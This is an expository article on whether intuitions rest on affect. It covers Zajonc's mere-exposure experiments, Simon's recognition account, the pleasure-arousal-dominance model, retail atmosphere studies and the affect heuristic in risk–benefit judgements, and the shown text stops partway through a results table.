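# Affect as the basis of intuition: gut feelings, the pleasure-arousal-dominance model and what they predict in judgement

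## What affect, intuition and gut feelings are

A gut feeling is a feeling for or against something that a person gives as the reason for a judgement but cannot explain. Someone viewing a flat to rent may feel within a minute that the place is wrong, even though the rooms are clean, the rent is fair and the landlord is polite. If a friend asks why, the visitor can only say that it doesn't feel right. Many psychologists think that in such cases the feeling comes first and the judgement is based on it.

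Affect is the general word for the feeling. It combines how good or bad a state or thing feels, called valence or pleasure, with its degree of activation, called arousal. The visitor's unease has negative valence and perhaps middling arousal. In *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, the psychologists Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) use the term core affect for the momentary state that these two dimensions describe. On their account, every pleasant or unpleasant feeling comes with some level of arousal, and core affect draws on signals from inside the body as well as on sights and sounds. The model most used to measure feelings adds a third scale, dominance, for how much in control a person feels.

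Affect covers both emotions and moods. An emotion is about something in particular and presents it in a certain way. If a landlord locks the front door behind someone viewing a flat, the visitor may fear the landlord as someone dangerous. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau belong to a tradition that treats affect as one ingredient of an emotion, which also needs ideas about what is going on. A mood is more diffuse. The visitor may have felt low all week, and that mood can influence how they see the flat even though the flat didn't cause it. Psychologists therefore distinguish integral affect, which is caused by the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which comes from something else, such as the weather or a quarrel on the phone. The person feeling them may find the two hard to tell apart.

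An intuition is a judgement ("this flat is no good") that arrives quickly and without reasons the person can state. This definition leaves out feelings because researchers disagree about whether intuitions involve them. Some writers include them. *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making* (2007) defines intuitions as "affectively charged judgments", which makes the link between intuition and affect true by definition, whatever the experiments find.

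Some quick judgements come without a gut feeling. In *Intuitive decisions on the fringes of consciousness*, Price and Norman (2008) distinguish two cases that are both often called intuition. In the first, a person has a conscious feeling but doesn't know what causes it, such as the sense of knowing a name they can't recall. In the second, a person answers an easier question than the one asked, without noticing the switch. The difference matters in practice because people can weigh a feeling they are aware of and decide whether to act on it, but they can't do this with a bias they never notice.

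### Three strengths of the claim

"Intuition rests on affect" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that feelings accompany intuitions, as when the visitor has a verdict and a feeling of unease at the same time. This would be true even if the verdict came first and caused the unease. A stronger claim is that feelings cause intuitions, so that without the unease the visitor would have judged the flat differently. The strongest is that an intuition is itself a kind of feeling, in which case the verdict and the unease are not separate and one cannot cause the other.

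The philosopher Loev (2022) defends the strongest version in *Affectivism about intuitions*. Loev's examples are intuitions about whether a statement is true, such as the intuition that exactly one line runs between any two points. Philosophers have mostly treated such intuitions either as beliefs or as a special kind of state, somewhat like perception. But people can have an intuition without the corresponding belief. For example, it seems true to many philosophers that for any condition there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it, even though they know that Russell's paradox refutes this principle. So an intuition inclines a person to assent but doesn't guarantee it. Intuitions also arise spontaneously, vary in strength, and can make a statement seem either true or false. Loev objects that philosophers who call intuition a special state can list these features but do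 little to explain them.

Loev points out that emotions have the same features. Someone with a fear of flying feels that the plane is dangerous while believing that it is safe. The fear is involuntary, can be faint or strong, and makes the person want to do something. Loev concludes that intuitions are emotional experiences, usually mild ones, which feel positive in relation to truth or negative in relation to falsity. They would belong among the epistemic feelings, which concern a person's own knowledge and thinking, such as the feeling that a face is familiar or that a word is on the tip of the tongue.

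A more cautious view is that intuitions merely accompany emotions. Loev replies that this would still leave us without an account of what intuitions are, and that it would be an odd coincidence for the features of intuitions and emotions to match. The coincidence is less odd than it looks, because any fast, involuntary process that delivers a result without showing how it was reached might produce states that come unbidden, vary in strength and can conflict with considered belief. The intuition about lines and points also does not obviously feel good. Loev answers that most emotional experience is faint and directs attention away from itself, which may well be right but makes the theory harder to test.

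Loev accepts that the question is empirical and calls the present evidence preliminary. The evidence is that people are more likely to judge a statement true when they process it easily, and that this ease, known as processing fluency, also triggers positive affect. The positive affect may therefore guide the judgement, but fluency might equally produce the feeling and the judgement independently. Philosophers also do not take it for granted that epistemic feelings are affective. In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, Proust starts by calling the matter unclear, though she goes on to argue that these feelings have their own valence and intensity.

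### Feeling before inference: Wundt and Zajonc

The idea that feelings come first goes back to the beginnings of experimental psychology. Wundt, one of its founders, arranged simple feelings along three directions in *Outlines of Psychology* (1897): pleasurable to unpleasurable, arousing to subduing, and strain to relaxation. He wrote that red is arousing and blue subduing, and that a person waiting for a sound feels strain until it comes and relaxation afterwards. The first two directions correspond to valence and arousal, but the third concerns expectation and is distinct from dominance. He later wrote that when an idea enters consciousness, its feeling arrives before its content.

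In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc revived that last claim, arguing that liking can come before analysis. The cognitive psychology of his day held that a person registers an object, identifies its features, weighs their value, and only then likes or dislikes it. Zajonc pointed out that a rabbit that sees something move in the grass has to run before it knows whether it is a snake. He argued that people choosing a house or a job also often know what they like first and collect reasons afterwards to satisfy others. His colleague Phoebe Ellsworth described getting halfway through a list of pros and cons about a job offer, seeing that it was coming out wrong, and looking for more pluses for the other side.

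Zajonc relied on experiments about mere exposure, the tendency to like things better after meeting them repeatedly. If this happened because people enjoy recognising the thing, as the older explanation held, the effect should vanish when they fail to recognise it. In a study by W. R. Wilson that Zajonc describes, participants heard random melodies in one ear while they followed a story in the other and checked it against a printed text. Afterwards they could barely tell those melodies from new ones (59% correct in one experiment and 53% in another, where guessing gives 50%). They still rated the old melodies higher, on average 4.12 against 3.30 in the first experiment and 3.66 against 3.03 in the second.

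Wilson, by then publishing as Kunst-Wilson, and Zajonc next showed 24 people irregular polygons for one millisecond each. They then presented pairs of one old and one new polygon and asked which the person liked better and which the person had seen before. Participants recognised the old polygon 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, but preferred it 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old shapes, while only five recognised them at better than chance. Participants were also much more confident about their preferences than about their memories.

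Zajonc concluded that affect and cognition are separate and partly independent systems. How far the polygon results support this depends on what counts as cognition. He granted that participants must have distinguished old polygons from new ones at some level, though not consciously. A critic who holds that every feeling follows some appraisal of its object can therefore argue that participants appraised the polygons unconsciously, and the data don't rule that out. Zajonc later claimed only that the two systems ordinarily work together and that affect can arise without a prior cognitive process.

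The study also did not measure feelings separately from choices, and this gap matters more for gut feelings. Zajonc took "I like this one better" to express an affective reaction. It may have been one, but participants had to pick a polygon even if they felt no reaction. The experiment does show that preferences can reflect past experience even when people don't consciously recognise what they saw.

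Direct tests of speed have given the theory less support. In 1909 Nakashima timed people's preferences and their judgements of qualities such as pitch and hue, and found the preferences no faster. Zajonc reasonably objects that the comparison was unfair, because people can see a tiny difference in hue without preferring either colour. In his own polygon data, people made liking judgements faster than recognition judgements, but the difference was only of borderline significance.

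### The rival account: intuition as recognition

The main alternative explains intuition without feelings. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist who studied chess players, held that an expert recognizes a cue in a situation, and the cue brings back something stored in memory that provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein endorse this as a definition of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitive errors, while Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions worked.

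Chess is the standard example of expert intuition. By one estimate, a master has learned 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and a familiar pattern brings a good move to mind without a search. Klein and his colleagues found something similar in commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they saw it would fail. The researchers had expected them to compare two options. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could identify babies with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Interviewers drew out the cues by asking about particular incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

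On the recognition account, the visitor to the flat might once have lived somewhere damp, and a faint smell in the hallway matches that place. The thought "Don't take this one" comes to mind without the memory behind it. The visitor may also feel uneasy, but the unease is a by-product, and the verdict would have been the same without it.

Recognition in Simon's sense need not be conscious. The nurses could not name the cues they used, and a child who can tell a dog from a cat cannot name them either. Zajonc's participants preferred polygons they did not recognise, but this need not contradict Simon's account. Simon holds that a stored pattern gives the person an answer, such as a move or a diagnosis, whereas on the affective account it gives a sense of good or bad, which the person then reads as an answer. Both accounts could be true of different judgements, or of one judgement at different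 moments, and Kahneman and Klein themselves write of a firefighter who "feels" that a house is dangerous.

Some intuitions seem hard to explain by affect. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind at once for the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half the students at leading American universities get this wrong, as do around 90% at somewhat less selective ones. The wrong answer is an intuition because it comes quickly and without reasons, but it is hard to see what liking or disliking would have to do with it. A defender of affect could point to a feeling of rightness that attaches to "ten cents". That feeling would explain why people stop checking, but not where the number came from.

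### Three questions for any gut feeling

We can distinguish the rival accounts only if we ask separately whether a feeling accompanies a judgement, whether it causes the judgement, and whether it makes the judgement more accurate. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

To show that a feeling accompanies a judgement, researchers need to measure the feeling, for example with a rating or a bodily sign like sweating of the palms, and show that it correlates with the judgement. The measure has to be distinct from the judgement, a requirement the polygon study does not meet. It also helps to know when the feeling began, because unease that starts after the visitor has decided against the flat cannot be the basis of the decision.

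To show that affect causes a judgement, an experimenter has to change the feeling and leave the information alone. Suppose everyone visits the same flat, but half watch a distressing film first. If that half turn the flat down more often, and the film has not also changed what they notice or remember, then affect has changed their judgement. Recognition alone would not predict this, since the smell in the hallway is the same for everyone. The result would show only that incidental affect can sway a judgement. Whether the flat's own integral affect does so on an ordinary day is harder to test, because anything that changes how visitors feel about the flat is likely to change what they know about it.

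The accuracy of a judgement can only be measured against an outcome, such as whether a flat turns out to be damp in winter. With enough flats, one could test whether visitors who went by their feelings judged more accurately than those who did not, or whether stronger unease went with worse damp. For pure preferences, the question of accuracy may have no answer, since there is no fact about which polygon a person ought to like.

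Kahneman and Klein hold that nothing in how an intuition feels, including its strength, shows whether it is correct. They put more trust in the setting in which a person learned to judge. Kahneman had met this problem as a young man assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He interviewed them, watched them in field tests, and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he found that he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

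## Pleasure, arousal and dominance: the model and its first predictions

The most common way to measure a feeling separately from a judgement is to score it on three scales: pleasure, arousal and dominance. Albert Mehrabian and James Russell proposed these scales in 1974, in a book about how rooms, streets and other surroundings affect people. Psychologists call this the PAD model, or the VAD model when they use "valence" instead of "pleasure".

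According to the model, three scores are enough to describe any emotional state, and those scores predict behaviour, in particular whether people approach a place or avoid it. Pleasure has held up well both as a way to describe emotions and as a predictor of behaviour, and arousal has held up fairly well. Psychologists still disagree about dominance.

### From the meaning of words to the state of a person

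The scales grew out of research on meaning. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words and other things on lines between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Someone rating "tornado" might tick near bad, strong and fast. With dozens of adjective pairs, many ratings are redundant, because when people call something good, they mostly also call it positive and optimistic.

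Factor analysis is a statistical method for removing this redundancy. It starts from the correlations between all the adjective pairs and looks for a few underlying scores that could have produced them. Each rating is then treated as a weighted sum:

rating = a × evaluation + b × activity + c × potency + remainder

Each adjective pair has its own weights a, b and c, and each thing that people rated has its own three scores. Good–bad has a large a and small b and c, while for fast–slow only b is large. In the usual procedure, the first factor accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible, the second for as much as possible of what is left, and so on until another factor would add little. The calculation doesn't include an interpretation of the factors, so researchers name each one by looking at which adjective pairs have the largest weights on it.

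Osgood's three factors were evaluation (good or bad), activity (active or passive) and potency (strong or weak). Evaluation accounted for about twice as much variance as either of the others. The same three appeared when people rated sonar signals and paintings, and similar ones when they rated faces, voices and postures. Mehrabian (1996), in *Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance*, writes that he and Russell thought the factors recurred because they reflect emotional reactions, which people have to any stimulus. It is hard to see what else would lead a listener to call a sonar signal "good".

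Mehrabian and Russell therefore wrote scales for the reactions themselves. Pleasure corresponds to evaluation and arousal to activity. Dominance corresponds inversely to potency, because a powerful thing makes the person facing it feel less in control. For example, a large barking dog is high in potency, so a walker who meets it feels low in dominance.

The model is useful for studying gut feelings because people rate their own state instead of the thing that prompted it. A visitor who reports feeling tense and unhappy in the hallway of a flat has described a state that may or may not lead to a judgement, whereas calling the flat "bad" is already a judgement. The two reports can still influence each other, since people who have decided against a flat may describe themselves as unhappy to match.

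The first version of the pleasure, arousal and dominance scales had six items each. In *Pleasure, arousal, dominance*, Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues (2014) list some of the original adjectives. Pleasure ran from unhappy to happy and from annoyed to pleased, and arousal from calm to excited and from sleepy to wide awake. High dominance meant feeling controlling, influential and autonomous. In people's responses to everyday settings, pleasure accounted for 27% of the variance, arousal for 23% and dominance for 14%. Random error and other feelings accounted for the remaining 36%.

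In 1977, Russell and Mehrabian gave the model a harder test, using 42 emotion questionnaire scales written by other researchers. According to Mehrabian, the three PAD scores explained almost all the reliable variance in these scales. Reliable variance is the part of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. For example, if a quarter of the variance in an anxiety scale is random error, a model can explain at most the other three quarters.

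This was a strong result, but all 42 scales asked people to describe their states in words, so it shows only that three scores capture most of what such questionnaires measure. The scores leave out what an emotion is about, for example, so fear of a landlord and fear of an exam can have the same pleasure, arousal and dominance.

Mehrabian later lengthened the scales to 16 items for pleasure and nine each for arousal and dominance. Their reliabilities were .97, .89 and .80, where 1 would mean no random error. Dominance is harder to measure than pleasure, even with a scale built for the purpose. Longer scales are usually more reliable, but length explains little of the gap between the two, because by the standard formula a nine-item pleasure scale would still reach about .95.

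The correlations between the new scales did not exceed .07, which Mehrabian takes as evidence that the dimensions are nearly independent. However, he had chosen pairs of words that differed on one dimension and were almost equal on the other two, so the low correlations were partly a result of his choice of words. They show that the scales can separate pleasure from dominance, but not that the two are unrelated in everyday life. Warren, Mulholland and Barker (2025) report in *Music and art* that, in the 1977 work, pleasure was almost uncorrelated with arousal (.03) but correlated .40 with dominance.

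### The Self-Assessment Manikin

Thirty-four adjective pairs take a while to fill in and have to be translated for every new language. The Self-Assessment Manikin, developed by the psychologist Peter Lang and his colleagues, instead uses three rows of pictures of a simple human figure. In the pleasure row the figure goes from frowning to smiling, in the arousal row from sleepy to wide-eyed with a burst in its chest, and in the dominance row from tiny to very large. In *Emotion Analysis as a Regression Problem*, Buechel and Hahn describe how people mark one of nine points on each row, so a complete rating takes three marks.

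Researchers have used the pictures to collect norms, which are average ratings of a standard set of words or texts. One set covers 120 short descriptions of situations. Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*, reprint some of the ratings, and a few of them show how pleasure and dominance can come apart:

| Situation | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
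|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a volleyball at the net and saving the game | 8.40 | 7.86 | 7.82 |
| Laughing with friends until the tears come | 8.56 | 7.65 | 5.8 |
| Finding a cockroach on a pizza | 1.92 | 6.89 | 3.95 |
| Having a panic attack in a crowd | 1.78 | 7.69 | 2.08 |

The first two situations are about equally pleasant and the last two about equally unpleasant. Within each pair, dominance differs by around two points on the nine-point scale.

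Measuring each dimension with a single mark is less precise than using several items. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) found reliabilities of .86 for the six-item pleasure scale and .74 for the arousal scale in a sample of 343 students. He estimated that a single item would reach only .51 for pleasure and .32 for arousal. A row of pictures may be more reliable than one pair of adjectives, but one person's mark is still a noisy measure. Averaging over many raters removes most of the noise, which is why norms can be precise. A study that relates each person's feeling to their own choice can't average across raters in this way, so it will tend to find a weaker link than the true one.

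Raters may also be unsure whose control they are rating when they score dominance. In a photograph of a snarling dog, for example, the dog is dominant and the viewer is not. In 1994, Margaret Bradley and Lang compared the picture scale with the adjective scales and found that the two methods agreed closely on pleasure and arousal but differed on dominance. They suggested that the picture scale tracks the viewer's own response better. Broekens and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they asked ChatGPT to rate 20 of the situations. Its dominance scores initially correlated −.39 with the human ones. When they added that dominance meant the control felt by the main person in the scene, the correlation was .93.

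### Fear and anger in numbers

Fear and anger are the standard argument for a third dimension, and the argument can be checked with a little arithmetic. In the 1977 study, 300 people rated emotion words on the three scales, with at least 27 of them rating each word. The published averages run from −1 to 1, with 0 as the neutral point. *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning* (2021) reprints these values, among others:

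| Word | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| afraid | −.64 | .60 | −.43 |
| terrified | −.62 | .82 | −.43 |
| angry | −.51 | .59 | .25 |
| sad | −.64 | −.27 | −.33 |

If each word is a point in space, the distance between two words is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. "Afraid" and "angry" differ by .13 in pleasure and .01 in arousal. On these two dimensions alone the distance is √(.13² + .01²) = .13, which is very small on a scale two units long. They differ by .68 in dominance, and including it gives √(.13² + .01² + .68²) = .69. The same calculation for some other pairs, including two pleasant words from the same study, gives the following:

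| Pair | Distance without dominance | Distance with dominance |
|---|---|---|
| afraid and angry | .13 | .69 |
| afraid and terrified | .22 | .22 |
| terrified and angry | .25 | .73 |
| afraid and sad | .87 | .88 |
| loved and triumphant | .18 | .83 |

On pleasure and arousal alone, "afraid" is closer to "angry" than to "terrified", which is implausible. Adding dominance corrects this, and the result doesn't depend much on weighting the three scales equally. If a unit of dominance counted as only half a unit of pleasure, "afraid" and "angry" would still be .36 apart, nearly three times their distance without dominance.

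Dominance adds almost nothing to the distinction between "afraid" and "sad", though, since arousal already separates them. It is most useful for distinguishing emotions that are alike in both pleasure and arousal, including some pleasant ones. People who feel loved and people who feel triumphant are both happy and excited, but only the triumphant feel in charge.

The choice of word affects the numbers. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition*, use the 1977 coordinates for six basic emotions, but their value for fear is the one for "terrified", as a footnote explains. This nearly doubles the two-dimensional distance between fear and anger. Warren and colleagues report that Russell and Mehrabian thought "angry" and "anxious" could not be separated without dominance. But Russell and Mehrabian's raters gave "anxious"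 a pleasure score of .01 and "angry" a score of −.51, so pleasure alone separates the two words. Perhaps some raters took "anxious" to mean "eager", as in "anxious to get started".

These are also ratings of what the words mean, which may differ from how people feel when afraid or angry. Someone can know that anger is associated with control and still feel helpless while angry. The coordinates give a reason to expect that fear and anger will affect judgement differently, but they can't show that this happens.

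### The dispute over the third dimension

Russell himself dropped dominance in 1980. He argued that feelings form a circumplex, a circular arrangement in which neighbours are similar and opposites face each other. Pleasure lies at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and relaxation at 315. Every other feeling combines some degree of pleasure with some degree of arousal.

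He tested the idea in several ways. He asked 36 students to arrange eight words around a circle, and ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted. Another 34 students sorted 28 emotion words into groups by similarity, and a scaling program then placed the words in a space so that similar words lay close together. The misfit fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but a third dimension reduced it only to .053. Finally, he analysed 343 students' ratings of how well the same words (with two near-synonyms swapped in) described how they had felt that day. Two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance, and the next three together added only 13.1%.

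Russell also had a conceptual reason for leaving out dominance, which he thought was a cause or consequence of an emotion and not part of the feeling itself. When he later introduced the term core affect, he limited it to pleasure and arousal and treated control as part of appraisal, the person's reading of the situation.

The statistical case is weaker than it looks, because factor analysis can only find differences that are present in the chosen words. Russell's 28 words include glad, pleased, happy, delighted, satisfied and content, but not proud, ashamed, helpless or triumphant, so dominance was unlikely to account for much. Mehrabian criticises personality research for the same reason, saying that researchers who include many items on achievement will "discover" that achievement is a major factor, but this criticism also applies to his own scales.

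A small share of the variance can still matter a good deal. Fear and anger did separate in Russell's data, though not on the first two components. When he extracted five components, "angry" and "annoyed" formed one, while "afraid" fell in another with "alarmed" and "astonished". Mehrabian also points to a 1987 study of 135 emotion words by Phillip Shaver and colleagues, who tried both two and three dimensions. They concluded that three were more informative and better distinguished the basic emotions.

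Russell can accept all of this. On his view fear and anger may have the same core affect, but they are different emotions because they include different appraisals. The disagreement is largely about where feeling stops and thinking begins, which matters for a theory of intuition. A difference between frightened and angry people's judgements is evidence that feelings shape judgement if control is something a person feels. But if control is a belief about the situation, the difference may only show that people with different beliefs reach different conclusions.

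Bakker and colleagues want to restore dominance to the model. They note that many researchers dropped it because it explained little variance, and suggest this was because studies had measured it with an unclear mix of adjectives. They also cite work by Mirella Yani-de-Soriano and Gordon Foxall in England and Venezuela, which found dominance as legitimate as pleasure and arousal for describing environments. Bakker and colleagues propose matching the three scales to an old division of the mind into feeling (pleasure), thinking (arousal) and acting (dominance).

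The complaint about measurement is a good one, but the proposed division is less convincing. It treats arousal as a form of thinking because words like "alert" and "attentive" describe mental activity, yet frantic excitement, at the top of the arousal scale, isn't obviously a way of thinking. The proposal would also remove dominance from affect altogether, which means accepting Russell's main point.

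Other researchers think even three dimensions are too few. In *The World of Emotions Is Not Two-Dimensional* (2007), Johnny Fontaine and colleagues had students in three languages rate 24 emotion words on 144 features, including appraisals, bodily reactions, facial expressions and urges to act. They found four dimensions, in order of importance: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. The last mostly sets surprise apart from the other emotions. Control probably ranked above arousal because many of the features concerned what people think and want to do during an emotion, which Russell's adjectives left out.

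*Unveiling the dynamics of emotions in society* also covers 24 emotions, rated on nine dimensions, and finds three factors. The third combines dominance with certainty and agency. This makes it hard to treat dominance as a simple sense of control, because a person can be certain of something they can't control, such as a death sentence.

The names of the axes are partly a matter of choice. Russell points out that rotating his two axes by 45 degrees gives one from depression to excitement and another from distress to contentment. The feelings stay where they are, so the new description is as correct as the old one. *Ousiometrics* (2021) proposes power, danger and structure in place of valence, arousal and dominance. Its results generally agree with Russell's circle except in the region that is both dangerous and powerful, where aggression lies. That region is close to where the circle, which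 lacks a dominance axis, has difficulty separating fear from anger.

### How far dominance differs from pleasure

Large word norms make it possible to check how much the dimensions overlap in ordinary vocabulary. The best known are the ratings of 13,915 English words that Amy Warriner and colleagues published in 2013. Buechel and Hahn report that Warriner's team collected the ratings from online workers, and that the average ratings correlated .95 with older norms for valence, .76 for arousal and .80 for dominance. When the team split the raters into two halves and compared the averages, the reliabilities were roughly .9 for valence and .7 to .8 for arousal and dominance, so people agree closely about which words are pleasant and less closely about the other two dimensions.

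Across these words valence and dominance correlate at about .7, so each accounts for about half of the variance in the other. This makes some sense, since pleasant things tend to be things people can manage, unlike diseases and disasters. But some of the overlap may come from the method, because raters who aren't sure what dominance means may go by whether they like the word.

Saif Mohammad's norms suggest that this does happen. His first list, from 2018, covered 20,000 words, and he has since extended it to about 55,000 words and phrases. People saw four words at a time and picked the highest and lowest on a given dimension, instead of giving each word a number. In the 2018 list, the reliabilities were about .9 or better for all three dimensions, and valence and dominance correlated at only about .5. A clearer task therefore seems to make dominance more reliable and more distinct from valence,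 though the two lists also differ in the words they contain.

The overlap can also be much larger. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) reports a correlation of .96 across 27 emotion categories, using scores computed from text rather than human ratings. But anger still scores higher than fear once valence is removed.

The correlation between pleasure and dominance depends on what people rate and how they rate it. For a mixed list of objects, dominance will often add little to what pleasure already predicts. Among unpleasant, high-arousal states, dominance may be the only one of the three scores that varies much. A study that finds no effect of dominance across mixed objects is therefore weak evidence about its effect among those states.

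### The first test: approach and avoidance in shops

Mehrabian and Russell designed their scales to predict what people do in a place. In their theory, surroundings produce feelings, and feelings produce approach or avoidance. Approach includes wanting to stay, look around, talk to the people there and come back. Arousal depends mainly on what they called information rate, which is high when a place is complex, changing or unexpected. A shop with crowded shelves, loud music and flashing signs has a high information rate.

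The theory predicts that people approach pleasant places and avoid unpleasant ones. Its more interesting prediction is about arousal, which should strengthen whichever tendency is already there. In statistical terms this is an interaction:

approach = b₁ × pleasure + b₂ × arousal + b₃ × (pleasure × arousal)

with b₃ greater than zero. To see what this means, suppose that b₁ and b₃ are both 1 and b₂ is 0. In a shop with a pleasure score of .5, raising arousal from 0 to .6 lifts approach from .5 to .8. In a shop with a pleasure score of −.5, the same change lowers approach from −.5 to −.8. Lively music should therefore help a pleasant shop and hurt an unpleasant one.

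Robert Donovan and John Rossiter introduced the model to retail research in *Store Atmosphere* (1982). They had students visit shops and report how they felt there and what they would like to do, such as stay longer or spend more than planned. Pleasure strongly predicted these intentions. Arousal went with a greater willingness to stay and to talk to the staff, but only in shops that the students found pleasant, roughly as the theory predicts. Dominance did not predict the intentions, and much of the later research on shops left it out.

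The study was limited in that its participants were students who reported intentions rather than actual purchases. They also gave their feelings and their intentions in the same questionnaire, and someone who ticks the favourable end of one scale may well do the same on the next.

Donovan, Rossiter and two colleagues dealt with most of these problems in *Store Atmosphere and Purchasing Behavior* (1994). They questioned roughly sixty real shoppers in two discount department stores a few minutes into their visit, and afterwards compared the time and money the shoppers had spent with what they had planned. Shoppers who felt more pleasure stayed longer and spent more than planned, even after the researchers allowed for shoppers' opinions of the store's prices and quality. Arousal was a less consistent predictor, so the study did not confirm the interaction as clearly as it confirmed the main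 effect of pleasure.

This is decent evidence that a feeling accompanies the decision to stay and buy, and the feeling was measured before most of the buying. But it doesn't show that the feeling caused the decision. A shopper who has just been paid may arrive in a good mood with money to spend, then enjoy the visit and spend more without either causing the other.

Experiments that change something in the shop give better evidence of cause. Holger Roschk, Sandra Loureiro and Jan Breitsohl combined 66 studies with 15,621 participants in *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (2017). Shops with music or a scent produced more pleasure, more satisfaction and stronger intentions to buy or return than shops without them, and warm colours produced more arousal than cool ones. The average effects were small to medium. So surroundings change feelings, as the first half of the chain requires,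 and they also change intentions, but the feelings might be a side effect rather than the cause of the changed intentions.

Jean-Charles Chebat and Richard Michon compared two models of their data in a study of scent in a shopping mall, published in 2003. In one, which follows Mehrabian and Russell, the scent produces pleasure and arousal, which lead to spending. In the other, the scent first improves shoppers' opinions of the mall and its products, and those opinions produce the good feelings. The second model fitted better. Zajonc and his critics had the same disagreement over whether liking comes before or after analysis. Comparing models in this way can't settle it, because a set of correlations often fits more than one causal order.

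Scent is also a poor tool for changing shoppers' feelings without changing their beliefs, because a shopper may reasonably take a fresh smell as a sign that the place is clean.

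## Nuclear power and other hazards: liking as a guide to risk

People who think a technology is dangerous usually think it does little good. In surveys since the 1970s, people have rated smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse.

Risk and benefit are different things, so it isn't obvious why people's ratings of them should be linked in this way. Roller blades, for example, offer fun at the risk of hitting a car. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. If a list contained equal numbers of things that are high in both, low in both, and high in benefit but low in risk, the correlation between risk and benefit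 would be +.5. In people's average ratings, it is often close to −.8.

### One feeling, two answers

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the link between ratings of risk and benefit depended on how people felt about what they were rating. People who liked an activity judged its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. They and two colleagues later proposed that people base both judgements on a single feeling. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, which means judging a quantity such as risk or benefit by how good or bad the thing feels.

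Suppose a survey asks how risky nuclear power is. A careful answer would need accident rates and some idea of what an accident does. Most people don't have this information at hand, but the words "nuclear power" bring up unpleasant images, perhaps of a mushroom cloud or a leaking drum, so they answer "very risky". When the survey asks about benefits, the same images bring the same bad feeling, so they answer "not very beneficial". The feeling produces both answers, even though nobody has compared the risks with the benefits.

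Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, use the term "affect pool" for the store of good and bad associations that people consult. Their account includes valence but not arousal or dominance, so equally unpleasant feelings of fear and anger should have the same effect on judged risk.

The 1994 finding was a correlation, and it could also be explained without feelings. People might deliberately weigh the risks of X-rays against the benefits and report that overall balance whichever they were asked about. If they thought the benefits outweighed the risks, they would then rate the risks as low and the benefits as high. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between the two explanations.

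### Ratings against the clock

The first experiment tested how time pressure affects the link between risk and benefit ratings. Weighing risks against benefits takes time, whereas a feeling comes at once. Hurrying people should therefore weaken the link if it comes from deliberate weighing and strengthen it if it comes from affect. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate 23 activities and technologies for risk and for benefit on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep at the end, and the rest had no time limit.

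The link was stronger under time pressure, but how much stronger depends on the calculation. When the researchers averaged each item's ratings and correlated the averages, they got −.80 with time pressure and −.75 without it. When they calculated a separate correlation for each student, leaving out the two most extreme items, the mean was −.45 with time pressure and −.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

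They also tested, for each item, whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The mean correlation was −.37 under time pressure and only −.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks the correlations were −.71 and .07, and for nuclear power −.30 and −.07. This method gives the most useful evidence because all the students are rating the same item. A correlation across items could arise because some items really are both more dangerous and less useful, but that can't explain a correlation across people rating a single item.

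Slovic and colleagues write that the link "increased greatly" under time pressure, which fairly describes the last result but not the other two. The unhurried students spent only about a second longer on each rating. If a second is enough to remove most of the link, the link may be fragile in people who have a reason to think.

The result is evidence against deliberate weighing, but weaker evidence for affect, because the researchers did not measure how anyone felt about the items. Hurried students might also have read the questions less carefully and given a general verdict when asked for a specific one.

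### Passages about one side only

In the second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew about each technology. They asked 219 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short passage about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student's passages covered only risks or only benefits, and presented them as either high or low. For example, the high-benefit passage on nuclear power described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity that didn't depend on imported oil, while the low-risk passage described federal inspectors at every plant.

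If people judge by feeling, a passage about only risk or only benefit should also change their rating of the other. Reading about high benefits should make people feel better about nuclear power and therefore judge it safer. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of passage. The last column of the table shows the results of *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the experiment with a much larger sample.

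| Passage | Feeling should get | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | better | risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | worse | risk rises | −0.14 |
| High risk | worse | benefit falls | −1.01 |
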